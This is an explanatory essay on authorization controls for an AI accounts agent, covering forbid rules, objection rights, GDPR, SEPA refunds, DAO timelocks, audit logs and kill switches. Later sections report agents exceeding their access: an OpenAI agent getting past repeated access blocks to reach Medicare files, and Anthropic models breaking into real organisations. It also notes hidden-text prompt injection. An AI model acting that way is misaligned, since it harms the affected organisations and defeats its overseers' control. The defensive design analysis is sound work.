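If S writes that it has changed banks, the agent can file a request with the new account number. A supplier editor then calls S on the telephone number already on file, because a fraudster would also supply a false telephone number. Payment of invoice 4471 waits until the editor has updated the account number.

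In Cedar, the firm could forbid the administrative operations outright:

```
forbid (
  principal in AgentGroup::"accounts",
  action in [
    Action::"changeLimit", Action::"alterLog",
    Action::"editSupplier", Action::"assignRole",
    Action::"createAgent", Action::"resetPassword"
  ],
  resource
);
```

Default denial would already refuse these calls. The explicit rule still blocks them if somebody later writes a permit that is too broad. Because the rule has no "when" clause, a missing field can't disable it.

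The rule covers only calls that go through the gateway. An agent running on the machine that stores the policy file can edit the file directly if its operating-system account has write access to it. The firm should keep the policies, the log and the supplier list where the agent's account has no write access. It should also check every tool the agent can use for another way to change them, such as a general database tool that can update the supplier table.

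### Whoever can grant can grant to themselves

Arguably, this only moves the problem, because the payments administrator, who can't pay anyone, can make herself a payables clerk and then pay. Banning administrators from granting themselves roles doesn't help much, since she could grant the role to an agent she controls.

The objection applies to the people above the accounts agent and to any agent that the firm uses for administration, but not to the accounts agent itself, which can't grant permissions. In those cases, the separation between granting permissions and using them is only as good as the controls on granting.

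A firm can require two people to approve every change that widens permissions. This takes far less work than reviewing payments, because a firm might change its rules five times a month while its agent makes 2,000 calls. But the administrator must not be able to choose the second person or reset that person's password, since she could then supply both approvals herself. The two people can still collude, or one can approve whatever the other sends.

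Delaying a permission change gives others time to notice it. The firm could let changes that narrow permissions take effect at once, and make changes that widen them wait one working day. A 24-hour delay would not be enough, because one that started on Friday evening would end before anyone looked. The rule must also cover changes to the delay itself, or an administrator could shorten it to zero and then widen permissions immediately. The delay is useful only if somebody reads the list of pending changes and can stop one, and an administrator may be able to remove that person's power to stop them.

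Records that the administrator can't alter don't prevent a bad grant, but they let the firm find and reverse it. One method links each entry $e_i$ to all earlier ones with a hash, a short fingerprint of the data:

$$h_i = \text{hash}(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the firm has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone she doesn't control, such as its auditor. The risk of being caught may deter a person who could lose her job, but it does not restrain an agent, so the firm has to rely on controls that act before an administrative agent makes a change.

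Delays and second approvals can block an urgent and legitimate change. Suppose S's old account has closed, its invoice is due at 17:00, and the only supplier editor is ill. *Emergency access*, often called "break-glass" access, gives a named person permission to make the change for a short time, such as an hour, while the system alerts others and records every step. The finance manager could use it to correct S's account after calling S, and somebody else would make the payment.

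An hour of administrative access can have permanent effects. In ARBAC97, a role stays assigned after the administrator who assigned it loses her position, which makes sense when she has changed jobs. Under the same rule, someone with emergency access could create a lasting grant in a few minutes. Anything granted in an emergency should therefore expire with the emergency access unless the usual approvers confirm it.

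An agent can request emergency access, but it shouldn't be able to grant that access. In Vuppala's test, the assistant went straight to the permission endpoint after being told about an absent owner and a deadline. An attacker could easily include both details in an email.

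## The right to object

An *objection right* is the power to stop or suspend an action without the power to start one. Someone with this right can stop a bad permission change before it takes effect, even if they aren't an administrator.

Suppose the warehouse manager has the right to object to supplier payments, and the goods on invoice 4471 arrive broken. He can stop the €1,840 payment. He can't reduce it to €1,540, send the money to another supplier, or search the firm's bank records for other problems. The notice he receives has to include enough for him to decide, which in this case is the supplier, the invoice number and the amount, but it shouldn't include anything he isn't otherwise allowed to read.

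Three other rights can also stop or undo a payment:

| Right | When somebody uses it | Effect on invoice 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Before the action, which can't happen without it | The payment waits until the finance manager approves it |
| Objection | Between the notice and the commit | The payment stops, but the agent can still pay other invoices |
| Revocation | While a grant is in force | The agent loses its authority to pay |
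| Appeal | After the effect | Somebody reviews the payment and may ask S for the money back |

A right to object saves the firm most of the work of approving payments, but it treats silence as permission. If the finance manager is asleep when a payment is due, the firm pays on time, even if she would have stopped the payment had she been awake. If the payment needed her consent, the firm would pay late.

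### Objections under the GDPR

Customer 208 already has a right of this kind over personal data under the GDPR's *Article 21 Right to object*. When an organisation processes data for a public task or on the basis of its own or another party's legitimate interests, the person can object at any time, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The organisation must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

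Suppose the firm's agent uses past orders to flag possible fraud and flags customer 208 because a previous tenant at the same address never paid. The customer can object and explain this. The firm must then show why its reasons outweigh the customer's. While it checks whether they do, the customer can have the processing restricted under Article 18, which generally means that the firm may store the data but not use it. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a firm without overriding grounds must also erase the data if the person asks. The customer can't use Article 21(1) to stop the firm from using an address it needs to deliver an order, because that processing is based on the contract.

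A customer can object to direct marketing without giving reasons, and the firm can't override the objection, whatever its own reasons. ISW Legal's *Article 21 Right to object* calls this right absolute. For the catalogue, the firm can record the objection by adding "direct marketing" to the prohibited purposes for the customer's address.

According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to object to processing of personal data*, the firm must tell people about the right in its first communication with them and offer an online way to object if it processes their data online. Article 21(5) also lets people object by automated means when they use online services. A browser or a customer's own agent could therefore send the objection in a form that software can read.

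Article 22 covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene, so the process is closer to an appeal than to an objection.

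In a second SCHUFA judgment on the same day, the Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it. The court also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. If the firm's agent scores customers and an employee nearly always follows the score, the decision may still fall under Article 22 even though the employee signs it.

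The Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus, which is still pending, would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also give people an unconditional right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests to develop or operate AI.

### SEPA direct debit

Millions of Europeans let companies take money from their accounts without approving each payment. In a SEPA direct debit, the payer gives a company a *mandate*, which authorises the company to collect future payments and the payer's bank to make them. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *SEPA Direct Debits* explains that in some older national schemes the mandate also covered both, while others required a separate authorisation for the bank.

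If S collected the €1,840 this way under the Core scheme, the version that consumers use, the payment would go as follows:

1. The firm signs a mandate for S.
2. S announces the amount and date two weeks ahead, unless the firm has waived this notice, as Mambu, a banking software company, describes.
3. The firm can cancel the payment until the end of the business day before the debit, according to a 2024 answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas (2024)).
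4. The bank debits the account.
5. For eight weeks, the firm can get the money back without giving a reason. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit (SDD)* calls this a "no-questions-asked" refund.
6. If the firm never authorised the debit, it has 13 months to claim a refund.

Like an appeal, the refund comes after the action has taken effect, but the payer doesn't need a ruling or the merchant's agreement to get it. According to GoCardless, a company that collects direct debits for merchants, the payer's bank credits the full amount at once and the merchant then has to return the money. The refund doesn't cancel the debt, so if the firm really owed S €1,840, S can still demand it.

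These periods should stay in place for some time. The scheme's 2025 rulebook still applies. None of the 16 major changes in the European Payments Council's *SEPA Direct Debit Core Scheme Rulebook Public Consultation on 2026 Change Requests* (2026) would alter the periods, and the resulting rulebook takes effect only in November 2027. New EU payments legislation is close to adoption, with a parliamentary vote planned for 14 December 2026, but The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that most of it won't apply until late 2028 or 2029.

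Companies can also agree to use a business-to-business scheme, which has no refund for authorised payments. Where a mandate gives no right to a refund, *Article 5 Requirements for credit transfer and direct debit transactions* of the EU's SEPA regulation lets the payer tell its bank to compare each debit's amount and frequency with the mandate before paying. In either scheme, a payer can cap the debits, block particular companies, or allow only companies on a list. A block registers the payer's objection in advance, so it works even if the payer never reads a notice.

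The accounts agent pays S by bank transfer, so the firm has none of these refund rights. It could pay regular bills by Core direct debit, which would give it eight weeks to object, but only with suppliers willing to accept the risk of a refund. For transfers, it has to leave time for objections before the money moves.

### Timelocks and vetoes

This difficulty is worse for blockchain organisations, because nobody can order a refund of a blockchain payment. Many therefore use a *timelock*, a program that holds an approved action for a fixed period before executing it.

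ENS (2026) describes such an arrangement. ENS gives readable names to blockchain addresses, and its token holders vote on software changes and treasury spending. After a vote passes, a timelock holds the resulting transactions for two days. During that time, any five of the eight members of the Security Council can sign to cancel them. The council can't propose anything, edit what the voters approved or move funds.

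Limiting the council to cancelling took extra engineering because, in the standard timelock program, the role that permits cancelling operations also permits creating them. An attacker who took over the council's keys could have tried to push through malicious changes. The designers therefore gave the role to a small separate contract that can only cancel, as ENS DAO explains. A firm faces the same problem when its payment software has one "manage payments" permission for both putting a payment on hold and creating one.

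The delay matters because an attacker may control a vote only briefly. In 2022, an attacker used a loan that lasted for a single transaction to acquire enough votes to control Beanstalk, a blockchain finance project. The attacker then approved and executed proposals that transferred about $77 million. A two-day wait between the vote and execution would have given others time to cancel the proposals. In July 2026, BonkDAO lost an estimated $20 million to a malicious proposal.

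One documented use of such a veto was a drill. In May 2025, janabe.eth submitted a proposal to the organisation RARI DAO so that its security council could veto it, and the proposal was cancelled (janabe.eth, 2025, *Test proposal DAO v2*). The drill is good evidence that the cancel function worked, but it provides little evidence about whether the members would recognise a real attack, since the proposal was labelled as a test.

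### When silence can count as permission

If the finance manager doesn't object to a payment, she may have approved of it, or she may have been on a plane. Treating her silence as permission is reasonable only if five conditions hold:

$$\text{silence counts} \Rightarrow \text{told} \land \text{understood} \land \text{had time} \land \text{could object cheaply} \land \text{effect can wait or be undone}$$

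A person can object to a payment only if she has been told about it. The gateway, not the agent, should send her the payee and amount, because the agent may misreport them. If the message bounces or goes to a mailbox nobody reads, the payment should go ahead only if she consents.

She also has to understand what will happen. If somebody changed supplier S's account yesterday, a notice saying "payment to supplier S" omits the important fact. Attackers take advantage of this. ENS recounts a 2023 attack on Tornado Cash, another blockchain project, in which voters approved a program that looked legitimate and then changed its behaviour. Careful readers could have examined the program and still missed what it would do. An objection window therefore works only if the action that runs is exactly the one in the notice. A digest of the exact payment can ensure this.

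The *time* she needs is easier to estimate. Suppose she checks her notices at random moments, on average once every $m$ hours. The probability that she sees a notice within a window of $w$ hours is

$$P(\text{seen}) = 1 - e^{-w/m}$$

If she checks every 12 hours on average, her chance of seeing a notice within a 24-hour window is $1 - e^{-2}$, or about 86%, so she would miss roughly one notice in seven.

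| Window | Seen in time | Seen with six hours left to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63% | 39% |
| 24 hours | 86% | 78% |
| 48 hours | 98% | 97% |

The last column matters if she has to call S before she can decide. It also shows that lengthening a short window helps more than lengthening a long one. But people don't check at random times, so the firm should count working hours, as it does for permission changes, or name a second person to receive the notices.

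Requiring several people to agree makes it harder to object in time. If each of ENS's eight council members checked on average once a day, independently of the others, each would have the same 86% chance of seeing a proposal within two days. The chance that at least five would see it is still about 98.5%, because three can miss it. But all five then have to examine the code, agree and sign in the time that remains. Members' absences may also coincide, for example if they all attend the same conference.

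Seeing a notice is also a long way from acting on it. In the two experiments on approval prompts, people refused only 13.6% and about 60% of the requests they should have refused. If either rate carried over to notices, the firm's 24-hour window would stop between 12% and 52% of improper payments:

$$0.865 \times 0.136 \approx 0.12 \qquad\qquad 0.865 \times 0.597 \approx 0.52$$

Both studies made people choose an answer, but a person can ignore a notice, so the true rate might be lower. On the other hand, a finance manager has the firm's money at stake, which might raise it. A longer window can't compensate for notices that people don't take seriously, and sending her 400 a month would probably make her take them less seriously.

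Objecting also has to be easy and safe. If the finance manager has to write a report for every hold, or gets the blame when a supplier charges a late fee, her silence may mean only that she wanted to avoid trouble. A single button that holds the payment and asks for a reason afterwards is better.

Finally, the effect must be able to *wait or be undone*. A supplier payment due on Friday can wait from Tuesday to Thursday. An email containing salary data can also wait, but nobody can undo it once it is sent. If an action can neither wait nor be undone, there is no period in which an objection would help, so the firm needs either somebody's consent or a rule strict enough to make consent unnecessary.

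The objection procedure in the EU's payment services directive, published on EUR-Lex, meets these conditions well. The Commission may adjust certain details of the directive itself, such as updating amounts for inflation. It must notify the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and the change takes effect only if neither objects within three months. Either can extend the period by another three months, and the wait ends early if both say they won't object. Both are permanent institutions with staff to read the notices, and the changes are small and technical, so this example doesn't show that silence from one busy manager is equally informative.

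### Objections as obstruction

Any right to stop things can be misused to stop things that should happen. Someone in purchasing who prefers supplier T could hold every payment to supplier S until S gives up the contract. By blocking every alternative to T, they would effectively choose the supplier without ever formally selecting one. A right to object therefore gives less power than an administrative right, but that power is not negligible.

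One defence is *standing*, which limits who may object and to what. The warehouse manager can hold a payment for goods he was supposed to receive, but not a rent payment. Standing won't stop people who qualify from misusing their right, and a firm that grants it too narrowly may exclude whoever notices the problem. A cleaner who sees that the goods are broken has no standing, so she needs to be able to tell someone who does.

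Another is to require reasons. ENS's council may cancel a proposal only on listed grounds, such as a breach of the ENS constitution or votes acquired through fraud, and not because members dislike a budget. Members sign agreements to follow this rule, and ENS has a process for removing anyone who knowingly breaks them. But the contract that carries out the cancellation can't check the grounds, so five members who gave false reasons could still cancel a legitimate proposal.

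A drawback of letting customers reclaim direct debits without giving a reason is that they can receive goods, pay for them and take the money back seven weeks later. Vixio reports that trade associations raised concerns about this kind of refund in August 2025, when they opposed extending it to all payments that merchants initiate. In the 2026 consultation, EBA Clearing, which processes payments for banks, asked for the merchant's bank to be able to reject claims that a debit was unauthorised. The scheme's working group recommended against this, but supported a new code for refunds due to fraud, which would give merchants more information without letting them block the refund.

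Whether people should have to give reasons for objecting depends on which mistake would do more harm. A wrongful refund leaves a merchant with a debt to collect, while a wrongful debit might leave a household without rent money. For the accounts agent, the firm could accept short holds without a reason and require a reason for longer ones.

*Holds that lapse* limit how long objectors can delay a payment. If $n$ people have standing, each may place one hold per payment, and a hold lasts $h$ hours, they can delay the payment by at most $nh$ hours, even if they take turns. With three people and 24-hour holds, the limit is three days, so a payment the agent proposes on Tuesday could still go out by Friday. To stop it for longer, an objector would have to convince someone with the authority to cancel it.

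If a hold lapses automatically, a fraudulent payment will go through unless somebody investigates in time. The decision point can reduce this risk by requiring consent once the hold expires, but then a baseless hold could delay the payment until somebody responds. Letting the payment proceed is probably the better default for a routine invoice from S, but not for a payment to a changed account.

ENS applied the same idea to the council itself. ENS DAO warned that anyone who took over all the council's keys could cancel every proposal, including any to remove the council. It therefore made the cancelling power expire after two years, when anyone can remove it. The current term ends on 16 July 2028, and only another vote can extend it. A captured council could still block the DAO for up to two years, which is a long time, but it would be worse if the council could renew its own power.

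The firm might also let an agent object to payments, such as an agent that compares invoices with deliveries. Hidden text in an invoice could then make the agent hold legitimate payments, much as a provoked refusal could stop payments under AgentCap. Since the agent can't start a payment, the attacker could use it to delay payments but not to obtain money.

### A veto that an administrator can remove

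In June 2026, Google changed Google Signals, a setting in Google Analytics that some businesses had used as a veto. Analytics measures visits to a website, and a business can link it to its Google Ads account. The setting let the business stop Analytics from collecting advertising cookies and identifiers, even from visitors who had agreed to them. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes this veto as "gone".

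According to Google's notice, Consent Mode, a separate tool that passes on each visitor's choice, has been the only control over the collection of that advertising data since 15 June. The Signals setting still exists, but it now controls only whether Analytics associates its data with signed-in users for reports on their behaviour. Google planned a similar change to the settings for personalised advertising later in the year.

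PPC Land's *Google strips Analytics of ad data authority in June 2026 consent overhaul* quotes an analyst named Ahava, who found that the change made no real difference for businesses that already had Signals on. For businesses that had it off, Google Ads could start linking visitors' data with their Google logins if the visitors had consented to advertising storage.

Google's claim that customers remain in control is partly true. A business can unlink the two accounts or have Consent Mode report a refusal for every visitor, and a visitor's own refusal still counts. But if a business had already objected by switching Signals off, that objection stopped working unless the business read the notice and objected again somewhere else.

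ITPro connects the change with a rise in compliance failures. The share of US sites that ignored visitors' opt-out signals rose from 81% to 87%, and the share of European sites that kept tracking people who had rejected cookies rose from 52% to 56%. The article gives no source for these figures, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Google's change from the effects of anything else that happened at the time. The figures also measure how often sites ignore visitors' refusals, which is a different failure from a business losing its veto.

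Google's change met the test for an administrative operation because it let Google Ads collect data that it couldn't collect before. It also broke the rule Fei and colleagues derived for changes to permissions, which requires that everything denied before a change still be denied after it. Google could have followed that rule by carrying each "off" setting over to the new control until the business chose otherwise.

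The finance manager's hold on supplier S is just as fragile if the payments administrator can delete it or rename the field where the gateway looks for it. If the field were missing, Cedar would skip the "forbid" rule and the payment would go out, even though her screen still showed the hold. The firm should therefore let only the objector or an agreed reviewer lift a hold, and should give the objector notice and time to object before anyone changes how holds work.

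## Operating all three rights without constant supervision

A hold on supplier S protects the firm only if somebody has time to place it, the gateway applies it, and nobody who wants the payment can remove it. Suppose the firm adopts these rules for its accounts agent:

- The agent may pay an invoice of up to €2,000 if the supplier is already on file and the invoice matches a purchase order and a delivery record.
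- The gateway notifies the finance manager of payments above €1,000, and she has 24 hours to object.
- Two administrators, neither of them the agent, can change the rules. Both must approve any change that widens a permission.

The weekly limit of €10,000 still applies. The rights then look like this:

| | Pay | Change rules | Object | Read the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | Matched invoices up to €2,000 | No | No | Outcomes of its own requests |
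| Payables clerk | Other invoices, with the finance manager's consent | No | No | Own payments |
| Finance manager | No | No | To payments above €1,000 and to changes in how holds work | Payments and holds |
| Two administrators | No | Yes, together | No | Rule changes |
| Supplier editor | No | Supplier records only | No | Own changes |
| Auditor | No | No | No | Everything |

The supplier editor is listed under "change rules" because a new account number lets the agent make a payment it couldn't make before. The finance manager can no longer transfer money herself, because she would otherwise receive the notices about her own payments.

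### Six cases

| Case | Outcome | Condition that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary payment | The bank pays after 24 hours | Every check still passes and nobody has objected |
| S's account changes after the check | The payment stops | The account on file is not the one in the notice |
| The finance manager objects at hour 20 | The payment stops | The objection came before the commit |
| She objects after the payment | The firm can only ask for a refund | The commit came before the objection |
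| The agent asks for a higher limit | The limit stays the same | The agent has no administrative right |
| An administrator tries to cancel an objection | The hold stays in place | Only the objector or an agreed reviewer can lift a hold |

Invoice 4471, for €1,840, is an ordinary payment:

1. On Tuesday at 14:00 the agent asks to pay S. The gateway looks up the purchase order, the delivery record and S's account in the firm's own records, then reserves €1,840 from the weekly limit.
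2. The gateway sends the finance manager the payee, account, amount and invoice number, and confirms that the message reached her.
3. On Wednesday at 14:00 nobody has objected. The gateway repeats its checks and, in the same indivisible step, marks the payment as sent.
4. The bank pays within seconds. The gateway logs the receipt and counts the €1,840 as spent.

Her silence can count as permission here because the notice reached her and the payment could wait. The agent would pay a €600 invoice at once, without notifying her first.

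Suppose the supplier editor changes S's account number on Tuesday evening. The second check fails, and the agent has to submit a new request. This time the gateway waits for the finance manager's consent, because a changed account is a common sign of invoice fraud. If she gives it on Wednesday or Thursday, S still gets its money by Friday.

In the third case, she hears at 10:00 on Wednesday that the goods arrived damaged, and places a hold. By the time the hold lapses 24 hours later, the warehouse has corrected the delivery record, so the invoice no longer matches it. Her objection worked because it came before the commit, and it didn't need to come within 24 hours. If an outage had delayed the payment until hour 26, she could still have stopped it at hour 25.

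If she first reads the notice on Thursday, the bank will already have paid. The gateway records her objection, and the firm can ask S for a refund. The log also shows whether the notice reached her on time, so the firm can tell whether she missed the message or the gateway was faulty.

An invoice for €2,300 might prompt the request for a higher limit. The agent can ask the administrators to raise its limit, but the request alone doesn't change it. The agent also can't split the payment into two halves of €1,150, because neither half matches the invoice. The clerk can pay this invoice with the finance manager's consent, which is better than raising the limit for a single invoice.

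In the last case, S complains about the hold and an administrator tries to lift it, but the gateway blocks the attempt. The administrator could propose a rule that lets administrators lift holds, but it would apply only to later holds. The other administrator would also have to agree, the change would wait one working day, and the finance manager would get a notice and could object. If both administrators persisted, they might eventually weaken the finance manager's right, but not quickly or without her knowledge.

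### What breaks when two rights are joined

If the agent could both pay and change rules, it could authorize its own improper payments, for example by adding an attacker's account to the supplier file. These payments would then pass every check, and the auditor would see a fault only in the record of rule changes.

If the finance manager could both pay and object, nobody else would hear about her payments in time to stop them. She could also hold the agent's payment to S and use the remaining weekly budget to pay supplier T. Because she has only the right to object, she can delay the payment to S but can't send the money anywhere.

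An administrator who could both change rules and object to payments might persuade her colleague to raise the agent's ceiling to €20,000, then raise no objection when the large payments go out. Her colleague may never see those payments. She could also hold legitimate payments until her colleague approved another change she wanted.

A firm with three employees can't fill every row of the table. Its owner can reasonably both set the rules and receive the notices, because the money is hers and the notices mainly protect her from the agent's mistakes. The agent still shouldn't be able to change its own rules.

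### Every effect has to pass an enforcement point

All six outcomes depend on the bank paying only when the gateway has permitted that exact payment. More generally, for every effect $e$ that an agent has on the outside world:

$$e \text{ happens} \ \Rightarrow\ \text{an enforcement point permitted } e \text{ beforehand}$$

In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached systems they had no permission to use.

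On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that this was part of a capability test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. It then retrieved public and non-public files from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

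*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of its models' hacking skills in a partner's environment. Because of a misunderstanding, the models had internet access even though their prompts said they were in a simulation without it. They gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped.

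A refusal from one agency did not limit where these agents could connect, and neither did a statement in a prompt. A working check on outgoing connections would have covered every destination, including ones nobody had thought of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now wants tests to have no internet access by default, and somebody to verify this before each test. It also recommends phrasing limits in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a false claim that there is no access can lead a model to treat real systems as simulated.

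#### Two designs and their tests

Two designs aim to check every action before it runs. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) places a mandatory decision between an agent and its tools. The software first rewrites each request in a standard form, so that "release payments to production" and "deploy the payments service to production" count as the same action. It then takes a fingerprint of that form and permits, denies or defers the action. Tools execute only requests that carry a signed permit for that fingerprint. If the software defers, a person's approval becomes one more fact in a new evaluation, so the finance manager's consent to a payment at the firm wouldn't override the weekly limit.

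Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* sets out a reference design for Cloudflare, a network and security company. The design checks tool calls in the software that runs the agent and connections at the network, so one check can still block an action if the other fails. It also removes permissions as a task proceeds. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. Before the model sees the report, the system cuts the agent off from the processor and its support desk. When text hidden in a ledger later tells the agent to send the account history to support, both checks block the attempt. Even a person cannot restore those permissions during the task, so work that needs them has to start as a new task with its own authorization.

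| Property | What Fatmi tested in Faramesh | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing gets round the check | None of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded | Assumed, no test reported |
| A failed check leads to refusal | All 200 timeouts and emergency stops led to deny or defer | Claimed, no test reported |
| Equivalent requests count as one | 10,000 requests gave a single fingerprint | No claim |
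| A repeated request has no second effect | No double execution in 1,000,000 duplicates | No claim |

Fatmi works for the company that makes Faramesh and ran the tests on one workstation, with tools built to reject unsigned requests. The zeros show that such tools reject them, but a particular firm could still have other tools that would accept them.

One of Fatmi's figures also fits poorly with those zeros. Without deliberate bypass attempts, Faramesh's "coverage" was 0.9993, which by the paper's definition means that about seven in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced, so the measure may include requests that never executed. Even so, the figure is weak support for a claim that nothing can bypass the check.

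Faramesh's guarantees also don't cover misuse by people with privileged access, so a firm using it would still need something like the two-administrator rule. Silverlock's whole guarantee likewise holds only if there is no path around the checks.

The accounts agent should therefore never hold a bank credential, and its machine should be able to connect only to the gateway. The firm also needs evidence from outside the gateway, because a payment that bypassed it would appear on the bank statement but not in the gateway's log. If the firm compares the two every day, a payment with no matching permit shows that payments can be made without going through the gateway.

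### When a check is unavailable

Nobody watches most payments, so default denial has to cover outages too. If the gateway can't complete a check because the ledger or the list of holds is unavailable, it refuses or postpones the payment.

Silverlock's design applies the same rule when it removes permissions. The system withholds protected data from the agent until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions.

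Blocking payments during a Friday afternoon outage can make an invoice late. But if the firm let small payments through during outages, an attacker who can cause an outage could decide when the checks are off. It is safer to submit invoices a few days early and have the payables clerk handle the urgent ones.

### Records that allow a replay

With a good enough record, an auditor can rerun a decision later without rerunning the agent. Fatmi's records contain the version of the rules, the decision, the time, and fingerprints of the action and the relevant facts. Each record also includes the hash of the previous one.

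If the auditor reruns the decision on invoice 4471 with the same rules and facts, the answer must be the same. A different answer points to a fault in the software or a false record. The auditor can also rerun past decisions with different rules. Before lowering the notice threshold from €1,000 to €500, for example, the firm could replay last month's 400 invoices to see how many extra notices the finance manager would get.

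A replay needs the facts themselves, though, and Fatmi's sample record contains only their fingerprint. The fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy of the supplier file is the right one, but it can't recreate a lost copy. The firm therefore also has to keep the old versions of the supplier file, ledger and holds.

If a fraudster's account was already in the supplier file, replaying the payment will only produce the same wrong permit. A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, such as giving up or looking for another way to pay.

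The events should come from the gateway and the other enforcement points, because hidden text can influence the agent's own account. Silverlock also wants each log entry to show whether the agent read or changed data, since reading 10,000 records poses a very different risk from modifying them. The entry should also name the person the agent acted for. The firm can do all this without storing every prompt and reply.

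### How much a sample can show

The auditor can't read every record, so she checks a random sample. Suppose a share $p$ of all actions are violations. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen actions include none is $(1-p)^n$. If she finds none, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

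| Actions checked, with no violation found | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this allows in 2,000 monthly calls |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 200 |
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |

She can get a tighter bound by combining the records from several months, but only while the agent and the rules stay the same. Once the firm installs a new model, the record from the old one is weak evidence about the new one.

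The bound also assumes that she recognises every violation she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the bound doubles to about $6/n$. She should draw the random sample after the actions have finished, so that neither the agent nor an attacker can tell which ones she will check.

Sampling works badly for rare events that do a lot of damage. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. If reviewers had read 1,000 runs at random, they would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. A sample with no break-ins would have supported an upper bound of 0.3% on the break-in rate, about 70 times the rate Anthropic found. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for the rest it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

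A review also can't reveal incidents in records that it leaves out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company didn't find until August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

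The firm should therefore check every high-risk payment, such as the first payment to a changed account, and a sample of the rest. It should draw the sample from the bank statement, because the gateway's log would omit any payment that bypassed the gateway.

### Alarms on repeated refusals

A refused call does no damage, but a series of refusals may mean that the agent is looking for a way round them. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the Medicare agent reportedly bypassed "repeated access blocks". An alarm after the first few blocks could have brought in a person before the agent got through.

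Suppose the firm's gateway wrongly refuses one legitimate call in 100, independently each time. An agent making 2,000 calls a month would get about 20 wrong refusals, and people would soon ignore an alarm for each one. Three wrong refusals in a row would happen by chance only about once in 500 months. Real refusals are not independent, because a ledger outage causes dozens at once, so the gateway should count refusals under a rule separately from calls it couldn't check.

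The firm also has to count refusals in one place. The Medicare agent had already failed at a different agency, but each agency could see only the attempts on its own systems. An agent's operator can more easily notice a pattern of refusals because all the attempts come from its own agent.

An alarm should prompt somebody to investigate but never widen the agent's permissions automatically. Repeated refusals may show that a rule is too narrow, but Silverlock points out that an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine. In the Agent Access Model, the system can propose a wider permission when refusals coincide with failed work. The people responsible for the task and the resource then decide whether to grant it, and the change applies only to later tasks.

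Someone at the firm also has to read the alarms, because the firm can't count on the organisation whose systems were accessed to notice. OpenAI had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, but didn't tell the Australian agency until 10 September. Information Age reports that OpenAI's email went to an address for tips from the public. The agency's security team saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the access. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

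### Stopping everything

If the alarm is serious, someone has to be able to stop all the agent's payments at once, which works like an objection to every pending and future action. The finance manager, the auditor and either administrator should each be able to do this alone, because a mistaken stop would only make a few payments late. Restarting restores the agent's permissions, so it should require both administrators, and the agent should have no part in it.

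The gateway can refuse every payment while a stop is in force, but this won't affect an agent that has found a way around the gateway. The firm also needs a way to cut the agent's network connection and an arrangement with the bank to block outgoing payments from the account.

Some stops have to be automatic, because an agent can make many calls before a person reads a message. During its high-risk tests, Anthropic now runs a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Any classifier will miss some attempts, so the tests still need a closed network.

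Payments in the queue should stay there during a stop, and the gateway has to check each one again after the restart. The firm should also rehearse the stop, including the call to the bank, on an ordinary working day. Otherwise it may find out only during a real attack that the person who can block the account is on holiday.
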